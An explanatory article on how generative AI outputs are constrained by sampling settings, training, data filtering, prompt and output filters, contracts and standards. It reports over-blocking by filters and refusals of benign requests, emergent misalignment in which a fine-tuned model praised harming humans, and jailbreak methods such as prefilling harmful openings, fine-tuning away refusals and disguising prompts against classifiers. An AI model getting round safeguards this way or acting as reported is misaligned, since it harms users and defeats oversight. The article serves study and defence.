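# Guardrails for Generative AI Outputs: How Technical Controls, Contracts and Standards Compare

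## Why can't a generative model's output be fixed in advance, and who can constrain it?

A generative model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces new text, images or code in response to a request, called a prompt. The author of a conventional program writes either the possible responses or the rules that assemble them. A generative model instead composes each response from statistical patterns in a very large body of examples, so the customer who asked for an answer is usually the first person to read it.

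Businesses that offer such a model to the public therefore want limits on its outputs. An output policy defines which outputs a business permits and which it forbids. A guardrail is any measure meant to keep the model's outputs within set limits, or to deal with the consequences when they fall outside. Engineers often use the word only for software filters, but a contract clause or a testing procedure under an industry standard can serve the same purpose.

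### Sampling one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software then draws one token by a kind of weighted lottery. That token joins the text and the calculation starts again for the next one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, give the formula for the probability of token i:

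pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the token's score, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. Raising T makes the probabilities more even, while lowering it concentrates probability on the top-scoring token.

Take a furniture shop that accepts returns within 14 days. A customer asks the shop's chatbot about returns, and the reply so far reads "You can send it back within". Suppose only three tokens are in the running: "30" with a score of 2, "14" with a score of 1 and "90" with a score of 0. The wrong answer scores highest because 30 days is the commonest period in the text the model learned from. At a temperature of 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "30" has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%. The same sum at other temperatures gives:

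| Temperature | "30" | "14" (correct) | "90" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the replies more alike but also more often wrong. The share giving the correct period falls from about a quarter to under an eighth. At temperatures near zero, almost every customer reads "30". To correct the error, the shop has to change the scores, for instance by adding its returns page to the prompt.

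Tests on real models are consistent with this, though they also show that a high temperature can do damage. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) asked 35 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) questions about supplied documents at four temperatures between 0 and 1. Across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, a temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60%, but a higher temperature produced fewer invented answers in 53%. Results for a single model rarely varied by more than 3 percentage points across temperatures, while the gap between the best and worst models exceeded 70. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), lowering the temperature of four models from 1 to 0 changed the share of 1,094 questions with complete answers by at most 0.46 percentage points.

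Other results favour low temperatures more clearly. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on engineering tasks. When they answered without a reasoning step, most did worse as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. One fell from 54% to 42%, though two newer models barely changed. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports that six of thirteen models lost 17 to 38 points on a hard multiple-choice exam when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, mostly because their answers ran to the length limit or never reached a conclusion. Deployed systems usually run between 0.6 and 1.0, so the worst of these losses fall outside normal use. A cautious business still has good reason to avoid high temperatures, but lowering the temperature removes only the errors that random sampling adds,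 not those already in the model's scores.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee the same reply twice either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which engineers sent one prompt to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts. All the replies matched for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which varies with traffic, affects the order in which the chips add up rounded numbers. This can change the total slightly, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all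 1,000 replies were identical. The change made the software slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26.

### Prompts that nobody foresaw

Even if the furniture shop makes its chatbot give the same reply whenever it receives the same prompt, the shop cannot know what the chatbot will write, because it does not know what customers will type. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list, whether as prompts or as replies. Besides the customer's question, the prompt can include the earlier conversation, the customer's order history and any documents the system has just looked up.

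*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) points out that training examples cover this space thinly. The prompts in any test do too. The problem grows with the number of users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) treats every query as having its own probability of producing a given bad output. Most of those probabilities are close to zero but a few are not, so a model can behave well throughout a small trial and still produce something dangerous among billions of live requests.

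Suppose one request in a million draws a seriously bad reply. A trial of 10,000 requests would have a 99% chance of finding none, while a service with ten million requests a day should expect ten. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability of a bad reply among sampled queries rises predictably as the number of queries grows, which let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested. Such forecasts are useful in deciding whether to launch, but a company can't use them to predict which customer will get a bad reply or what it will say.

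### Three separate uncertainties

A business cannot know in advance what a generative model will produce. It may also be unclear whether a given output breaks the output policy and, whatever the policy says, what harm will follow and who will pay for it. These uncertainties are separate, so a measure that resolves one may not resolve the others.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random seed (the number that initializes the random sampling). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests drew a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers, so the output for those requests was uncertain. The uncertainty varied by topic. Among requests for copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies fell in the same category, while none of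 the requests about self-harm were. Larsen's explanation is that training gives clear guidance on self-harm, whereas it is debatable whether quoting a song or a book does any harm.

The people running such tests meet the same difficulty when they mark the answers. Larsen gave two AI judges the same written instructions, and they agreed on 89% of the replies that both labelled. Some of the disagreement is presumably judge error, and larger models than those tested may refuse more consistently. But when a rule is ambiguous, any model or marker can still interpret it differently.

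François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, distinguish a hazard, which is a source of possible harm, from a risk, which takes into account how likely and how severe the harm is, and from the harm itself. The chatbot's sentence about 30 days is a hazard. Most customers who read it will never return anything, but one may try to return a sofa after three weeks and be refused. No one can tell from the sentence alone whether that customer will bear the loss, whether it will move to the shop, or whether the shop will try to recover it from the company that supplied the model.

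An output can also comply with the policy and still do harm. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski describe outputs that give plausible but inaccurate financial advice, or discriminate unintentionally, yet contain no banned words and trigger no filter. The three work for a vendor in the field and have an interest in saying so, but the point holds regardless, because legal liability depends on who relied on the words and for what. Conversely, a swear word in a private draft may break a policy and hurt nobody.

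Variation in a model's output matters more when the text triggers an action. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support system in which the model writes commands for other software. A difference of a few tokens might only change the wording of a chat reply, but in this system it determines whether the software looks up an order or escalates the case to a human.

### Misses and over-blocking

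Suppose the furniture shop writes an output policy that allows the chatbot to discuss products, orders and returns, but not to promise a refund outside the published terms or explain how to hurt anyone. To enforce the policy, the shop adds a filter, a component separate from the model that inspects prompts or outputs and can block them.

A miss, or false negative, is a forbidden output that a control fails to stop. For example, a customer asks about a lamp bought two months ago, the model writes that a full refund is on its way, and the filter lets the message through. Over-blocking, or a false positive, occurs when a control stops something the policy permits, such as when a customer asks how to kill the alarm on a smart wardrobe and the filter blocks the question because it contains the word "kill".

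Reducing one of these two errors tends to increase the other. Many filters rely on a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to break the policy, and someone has to choose the score at which blocking begins. A stricter threshold catches more bad refund promises but also wrongly blocks more help for people with noisy wardrobes. Ramnauth and colleagues describe this trade-off in commercial moderation filters. No filter has yet eliminated both errors.

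Both terms depend on the policy. If the shop's policy doesn't cover accuracy, the wrong sentence about 30 days is not a miss, however much it costs, because the filter applied the policy correctly. The fault is in the policy, so a better filter would not fix it.

### Who can control what

Four parties can be involved when a model's output causes harm. The provider develops the model and offers access to it. The deployer builds it into a product or service, as the furniture shop did. The user types the prompts. A third party is anyone else the output affects, such as a person the chatbot writes something false about. A provider that runs its own public chatbot is also the deployer.

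The provider has the most control. It decides how the model is trained, adds its own filters and chooses which settings customers can change. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for businesses moving to newer Claude models, a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or later returns an error if it sets the temperature to anything but the default. Anthropic recommends steering the model through the prompt instead, and adds that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs". Claude Opus 5 also comes with classifiers that can refuse requests about cybersecurity. A deployer that dislikes either decision can complain or change supplier, but it can't change the model itself.

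Deployers control the system around the model. They write the standing instructions, choose the documents the model draws on, add their own filters, and decide whether the system can issue a refund or only talk about one. François and colleagues call the people who build these systems "often the final link" in putting safety rules into practice. They note that most models sold as an online service come with some safety mechanisms built in. With an open-weight model, adding those mechanisms falls largely to the deployer, who can also alter the model itself. The provider cannot recall a copy once someone has downloaded it.

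Users control their prompts and what they do with the answers. They may be careless or malicious, and François and colleagues observe that a user's intent is hard to discern and can shift over time. A third party, such as someone a chatbot defames, did not choose the model, write the prompt or agree to any terms, and in most cases can act only after the damage, by complaining or taking legal action.

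### Controls by when they act

Technical controls affect the output and whether it complies with the policy, and they can act before, during and after generation. Before generation, the provider can train the model towards some responses and away from others, and the deployer can write instructions or filter the incoming prompt. During generation, software can restrict which tokens the model may sample, for example so that the reply fits a fixed form. Afterwards, a filter can inspect the finished text before the user sees it, and if the model can trigger actions, another check can review each command before it is executed.

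Contracts can set terms before anyone uses a model. An acceptable use policy lists what customers may not use the model for, and a warranty promises that something about the product is or will be true, with a remedy if it is not. Other clauses apply after a loss. An indemnity obliges one party to cover another's losses from specified claims, and a liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. None of these clauses directly changes the model's output, though the prospect of paying may change how carefully a company builds and tests.

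Standards apply to the organisation and its tests. A management-system standard sets requirements for how a company runs its processes, such as who assesses risks and who reviews incidents, but not for what its product does. A code of practice is a set of detailed commitments that firms sign, often to show that they comply with a law. Other standards cover what to measure in a test and what score counts as a pass. The furniture shop might never read any of these documents and see only a certificate that its supplier attaches to a bid.

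## What does training a model to follow rules achieve, and where does it give way?

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers from which it computes a score for every token, whereas changing the temperature or the prompt leaves them as they were. Enough training on the furniture shop's terms could make "14" score higher than "30" even with no returns page in the prompt. Providers mostly use training for broader rules, such as declining to help with weapons or not inventing facts.

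### From predicting text to following instructions

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, only teaches it to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, which doesn't make it an assistant. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, a 2020 model, to write a short story in French about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three similar requests instead of a story.

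The remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to change how it responds. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the standard recipe to turn GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The difference between two answers' scores gives the estimated odds that a person would prefer one to the other, so a difference of 1 means a 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer.

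In the last step the language model answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the software adjusted the language model's parameters to raise the score. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Leaving out an optional term that protects skills learned in pretraining, it maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability of that answer under the model in training, and π₀(y|x) its probability under the earlier model, which had only imitated the contractors. The second part penalises drifting from that earlier model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so without the penalty the language model would move towards whatever strange text the reward model overrates.

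The formula has a known best solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r/β). Suppose a customer asks the furniture shop for a refund outside its terms. The imitation-trained model wrongly promises one 20% of the time, and the reward model scores that promise 4 points below the proper answer. Under the best solution with β at 1, the model makes the promise 0.46% of the time. Doubling β raises this to 3.3%, and halving it lowers it to about one in 12,000. No setting brings it to zero, because an exponential is never zero. Real training only approximates this solution, and the quality of the result depends on the reward model. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the preferences of contractors whose rankings were in the training data, and 70% for contractors whose rankings were not.

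Training still brought large gains. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. In tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3, but this advantage disappeared without the instruction. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. OpenAI had trained the model to do what the user asked rather than to follow an output policy.

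### Written rules and partial answers

Rankings also don't put the policy in writing, and, as Ramnauth and colleagues point out, they carry the assumptions and biases of the people who made them. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, another method from 2022, starts from a written list of principles. The model uses the list to criticise and revise its own answers, and developers use those critiques to train the preference model and fine-tune the main model.

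OpenAI later developed a related method, deliberative alignment, for its reasoning models o1 and o3, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Engineers put the relevant policy text in the prompt, tell the model to consult it, and record the model's reasoning and answer. A second model with access to the policy discards unsafe examples. The engineers then delete the policy from the prompt and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the user's request alone. After enough of this training, the model can apply the policy without having it in the prompt.

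Until 2025, the policies mostly gave the model two choices in responding to a user, to comply or to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how badly this can work. They gave o3 two versions of a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance. The model fully answered the version in neutral engineering language but refused the blunter one, although the same information would have answered both.

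For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI changed the question to whether the answer would materially help someone do harm. The model learned to give a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal with a reason and suggested alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the reward is r = h × s, where h measures helpfulness and s measures compliance with the policy, each between 0 and 1. To take illustrative values, a complete but dangerous answer scores 1 × 0 = 0, a curt refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a useful overview that leaves out the dangerous part might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training favours the overview. Similarly, if someone demands a refund after two months, the furniture shop's chatbot could explain the terms and point them to the complaints form.

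Yuan and colleagues tested the change by comparing GPT-5 with o3, which differ in many respects besides safety training, and by comparing two smaller models that differed only in safety training. Human reviewers assessed the smaller models' answers to prompts about illicit behaviour from real ChatGPT traffic. They judged 90% of the new-style answers safe, against 87% from the refusal-trained model, and found the new style more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. The method therefore mainly improved helpfulness without reducing safety, although automatic grading found the new-style model slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit activity. The differences between GPT-5 and o3 were larger, and GPT-5's unsafe answers were less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, against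 42.7% of o3's.

OpenAI ran these tests on its own products, but other work is consistent with the results. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company preferred answers that were within policy and more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

Even so, reviewers judged a tenth of the answers unsafe. The prompts were difficult and far from ordinary traffic, but the result is typical. Training makes bad outputs rarer everywhere, including in reply to prompts nobody foresaw, which no list of banned words can do. But it doesn't show whether any single reply is safe, which is why Ramnauth and colleagues call its guarantees statistical rather than formal. A business that needs to know whether a particular reply is acceptable has to check it separately.

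### Removing dangerous material before training

Fine-tuning changes how a model tends to use its knowledge but mostly leaves that knowledge in place. A developer can instead try to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model by deleting documents on the subject before pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering. They publish little about what they remove or how well it works.

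The fullest public test comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag every document with at least two suspect terms, about 8% of the total. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents. A milder one used a classifier to check some of them and kept those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

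The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about biological threats, they did no better than chance when they could not guess from a list of possible answers. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing subject by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps at most.

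It is unclear how far to trust this resistance. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test on the same models, in which much of the advantage vanished when the researchers changed how the weights were represented without changing the model's answers. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen the method, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out the medical documents and then, after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. In a model of about a billion parameters, undoing this took 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning, 20 times as many as undoing filtering alone.

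That is still about 0.01% of the text the model had learned from. The figure for filtering alone, 0.1 million tokens, is far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one did, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their model could answer questions.

Filtering also has drawbacks. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of what it removed was harmless, and the developers lost over 8% of their training data. Filtered models can also still use the missing information when it is supplied. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it without difficulty, so a model that can search the web may regain what its developer took out.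 Filtering also seems to do little about toxic language or a willingness to help with bad requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a few documents and fails for tendencies that don't depend on such knowledge.

Hacking may be a hard case for a related reason. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model built on its Kimi K3. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, an article for The Next Web, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version of the new model trained on the full data solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. Removing the material therefore reduced the new model's gain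 over Kimi K3 by less than a fifth.

A plausible explanation is that finding flaws in programs relies heavily on the same skills as writing and repairing them, which Moonshot was trying to improve. K3.1 Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. Since most of the hacking ability remains, much depends on whether the model declines to use it. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the older Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations when American and British government testers asked it to.

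### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A model trained to refuse usually does so in its opening words, and much of its safety can depend on them. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained versions of two small models, Llama 2 and Gemma, with versions that had only been pretrained. On 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. The pretrained-only version gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions. Starting its replies with a refusal phrase, with no other change, cut that to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase, because text that begins as a refusal tends to continue as one.

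The effect works in reverse too. When a reply already began with a few tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples. People who write model answers don't naturally write one that starts to explain a burglary and then refuses, and a model that always opens with a refusal is rarely penalised for what it would have written otherwise. A harmful opening can arise by chance during sampling or because an attacker induced it. Adding training examples that start with harmful text and then switch to a refusal made the models more robust.

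The weakness that study found has persisted. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) finds that most safety fine-tuning still concentrates on the first few tokens. In *First Token Matters* (2026), Yang, Yu and colleagues studied small open-weight reasoning models, which tend to open with "Okay" or "Alright" even when they go on to refuse. The internal signal associated with refusal dropped sharply at the first token of the reply. Starting the reply with a single safety-related word cut harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in a 7-billion-parameter model.

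The repair also increased wrongful refusals. On a separate test of over-blocking, a fixed safety phrase at the start raised the larger model's rate of wrongful refusals from 5.2% to 22.4%. A specially trained opening token kept the rate to 11.6%, but gave only limited protection against strong jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to block.

### Fine-tuning that undoes earlier fine-tuning

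Safeguards that take little training to install can also take little to remove. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. After six parameter updates, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes again came in the first few tokens.

It can also happen by accident. O'Brien and colleagues took models with a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject, and fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The safeguard soon stopped working, though none of the articles concerned biological threats. The models with filtered training data were unaffected. So a deployer that fine-tunes a model on its product catalogue can't assume that the provider's safety tests still apply, and should run its own tests afterwards.

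Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it behave worse across unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. On eight selected open questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as praise for harming or enslaving humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

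A control experiment suggests why. When the requests in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same code caused almost none of the broad change. The model seems to have learned the implied bad faith along with the bad code. Researchers at OpenAI later found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse the change, but somebody has to notice it first. The furniture shop could miss it, because it would probably test its fine-tuned chatbot only on questions about furniture.

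### Long conversations

In the reinforcement learning that Ouyang and colleagues described, each exercise ended after one reply, but real conversations continue. Ramnauth and colleagues argue that serious failures in settings such as therapy or teaching often build up gradually, through individually acceptable replies. One of their examples is a support chatbot that follows its instructions on self-harm when a user states the risk plainly but misses the risk when the signs accumulate over several turns.

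Tests in which people deliberately attacked models support the concern. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), people tried to break defended models over several turns of conversation. They succeeded with more than 70% of a standard set of harmful requests, whereas automated single-turn attacks on the same defences had succeeded less than 10% of the time. Human ingenuity accounts for some of that difference, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of conversation length, and it doesn't estimate what happens to ordinary users. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

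Long conversations would be riskier even without such a decline. If each reply has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being bad, a conversation with 200 replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one bad reply.

### What travels with an open-weight model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the provider's filters, but every copy includes the effects of training because they are in the parameters. Training is therefore the main technical control that still works after a provider releases the weights.

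Training is also the control most exposed to the user, because anyone who holds the model's parameters can keep training them, even if the licence forbids it. Refusals are the easiest to remove, as the six updates to Llama 2 showed. Restoring missing knowledge seems to take more effort, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists resistance to harmful fine-tuning as an unsolved problem.

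O'Brien and colleagues think 10,000 training steps is a weak barrier by itself, since anyone equipped to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be scarcer. The fairly harmless research collection they used cost over $200,000 to make, including its test questions. A dangerous collection might require much rarer expertise, though nobody has yet measured how good it would need to be.

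## How well do filters on prompts and outputs work?

On a hosted service, filters can check every prompt before the model answers and every reply, either once it is complete or while the model is still writing it. Someone who downloads the model gets the effects of its training but not the filters.

### From word lists to probes

The simplest filter blocks any text that contains a word on a banned list. Pattern matching does the same for strings with a fixed format, such as the sixteen digits of a payment card number. Both work well when the forbidden item always looks the same. But they ignore context, which is why the furniture shop's filter blocked the customer who wanted to kill the alarm on a wardrobe. They also miss any request that avoids the listed words.

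A trained classifier takes more work to build. Developers collect texts, label each one as breaking the policy or not, and train a model to predict the label. The classifier can then detect a threat that contains no banned word, but how well it works depends on its examples. One trained on abusive posts, for example, won't detect a leaked home address.

A more expensive option is to use a second language model as a judge. The developer gives it the policy and the text and asks whether the text violates the policy. Changing the policy may then require only new instructions, not retraining. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are language models fine-tuned for this job, and common versions have 8 billion parameters. Running one on all traffic adds the cost of a second model.

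Probes are an exception to this order, because they are sophisticated and almost free to run. As a language model processes a token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, at each of its layers, and normally discards them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

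p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b)))

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, estimates that a probe on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has also used probes, which it calls activation classifiers, to detect cyber abuse. But a probe needs access to the activations, so a furniture shop that rents a model through a provider's interface can't add one.

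### Choosing a threshold

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) measures the trade-off between missing harmful prompts and blocking harmless ones as a filter's threshold changes. Jev is a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that answers a developer's question with a probability instead of text. The researchers used it to screen prompts for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. They tested 520 plainly harmful requests, 200 harmful ones worded much like innocent questions, and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how best to choke an opponent in judo.

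| Setting | Plainly harmful, answered (of 520) | Less obviously harmful, answered (of 200) | Harmless, refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 349 | 178 | 3 |
| Block at 0.5 or above | 2 | 15 | 27 |
| Block at 0.765 or above | 4 | 29 | 10 |

When the threshold was raised from 0.5 to 0.765, the filter blocked 17 fewer harmless prompts but let through 16 more harmful ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much damage each kind of error does, which the scores don't measure.

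The filter would probably have less effect in front of a larger model, because larger models usually refuse more prompts on their own. An "answered" prompt also didn't always produce anything dangerous, since one of the researchers checked 40 of the unfiltered answers to harmful prompts and found that 34 were harmful. The harmless prompts were deliberately confusing, so ordinary customers would see far fewer than 27 refusals in 250.

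A threshold chosen on one set of prompts may also perform differently on another. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used 60% of their prompts to find a threshold that kept the rate of wrongful refusals under 10%. On the remaining prompts, the same threshold produced a rate of 14%.

The researchers also tried a second check. If a prompt scored between 0.3 and 0.9, Qwen answered it and Jev then scored the reply. This arrangement refused 10 harmless prompts and answered 40 harmful ones. The single threshold of 0.765 also refused 10 harmless prompts but answered only 33 harmful ones. Six of the 13 replies the second check blocked were harmless. Better thresholds gave the two-step version a small advantage, but it disappeared on prompts the researchers had set aside. A deployer with limited time may gain more from tuning one filter than from adding another.

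Some providers knowingly set filter thresholds that block many legitimate requests when missing a harmful one could be catastrophic. Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a model released in 2026, to block some requests that it knew were probably benign. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger than in any earlier launch. To soften the effect, Anthropic passed flagged cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, instead of refusing them. It also accepted that its biology filters would produce many false positives, because misuse could be catastrophic.

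Fable 5 also had safeguards against requests about developing advanced language models, and at first users could not see when these took effect. After complaints, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible. Anthropic reported fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but more than for Opus 5, a less capable model.

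### Why most flags can be wrong

When forbidden text is rare, most of the text that even an accurate filter flags is harmless. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, 100 of which are forbidden, and its filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 0.05% of the rest. The filter stops 95 forbidden exchanges and about 500 harmless ones (0.05% of 999,900), so only about one in six of its flags is correct.

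In general, the share of flags that are right is

c·f / (c·f + w·(1 − f))

where f is the forbidden share of traffic, c the proportion of forbidden exchanges that the filter catches, and w the proportion of permitted ones that it wrongly flags. With 1,000 forbidden exchanges in the million, 66% of the same filter's flags would be right, and with 10 only 2% would be. In a laboratory test where half the prompts are forbidden, the figure would be 99.9%. A vendor can therefore quote an impressive result for a filter whose flags are mostly mistaken in daily use.

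A stricter threshold might catch 99% of the forbidden exchanges and wrongly flag 0.5% of the others, stopping four more bad outputs and about 4,500 more good ones. That trade-off may be reasonable if the bad outputs are instructions for a nerve agent, but hardly if they are swear words. A single flag is also weak evidence against the user, so a service that suspended accounts after one flag would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong. It makes more sense to treat a flag as a reason for a closer look.

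### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented filters of this kind guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. The developers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. They had Claude generate many example prompts and replies from the list, then translated some into other languages and rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks. They used the examples to train one classifier to check prompts and another to check outputs.

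Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype by looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten such questions, but none found a universal jailbreak. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

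The company tested a revised version of its classifiers on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The share that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computing use by 23.7%. They also raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

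In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make this system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than a real attack because participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation it could have repaired weaknesses as they appeared.

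#### The 2026 system

The first version assessed prompts and outputs separately. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this by making the prompt and the output each look harmless on its own. Such disguises also made the model less capable. In a test of two disguises, its score on a hard science exam fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The researchers worried that better disguises would reduce the model's capability less.

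A classifier that scores the reply together with the prompt replaced the one that scored prompts. It checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes and can stop the reply partway. The change halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

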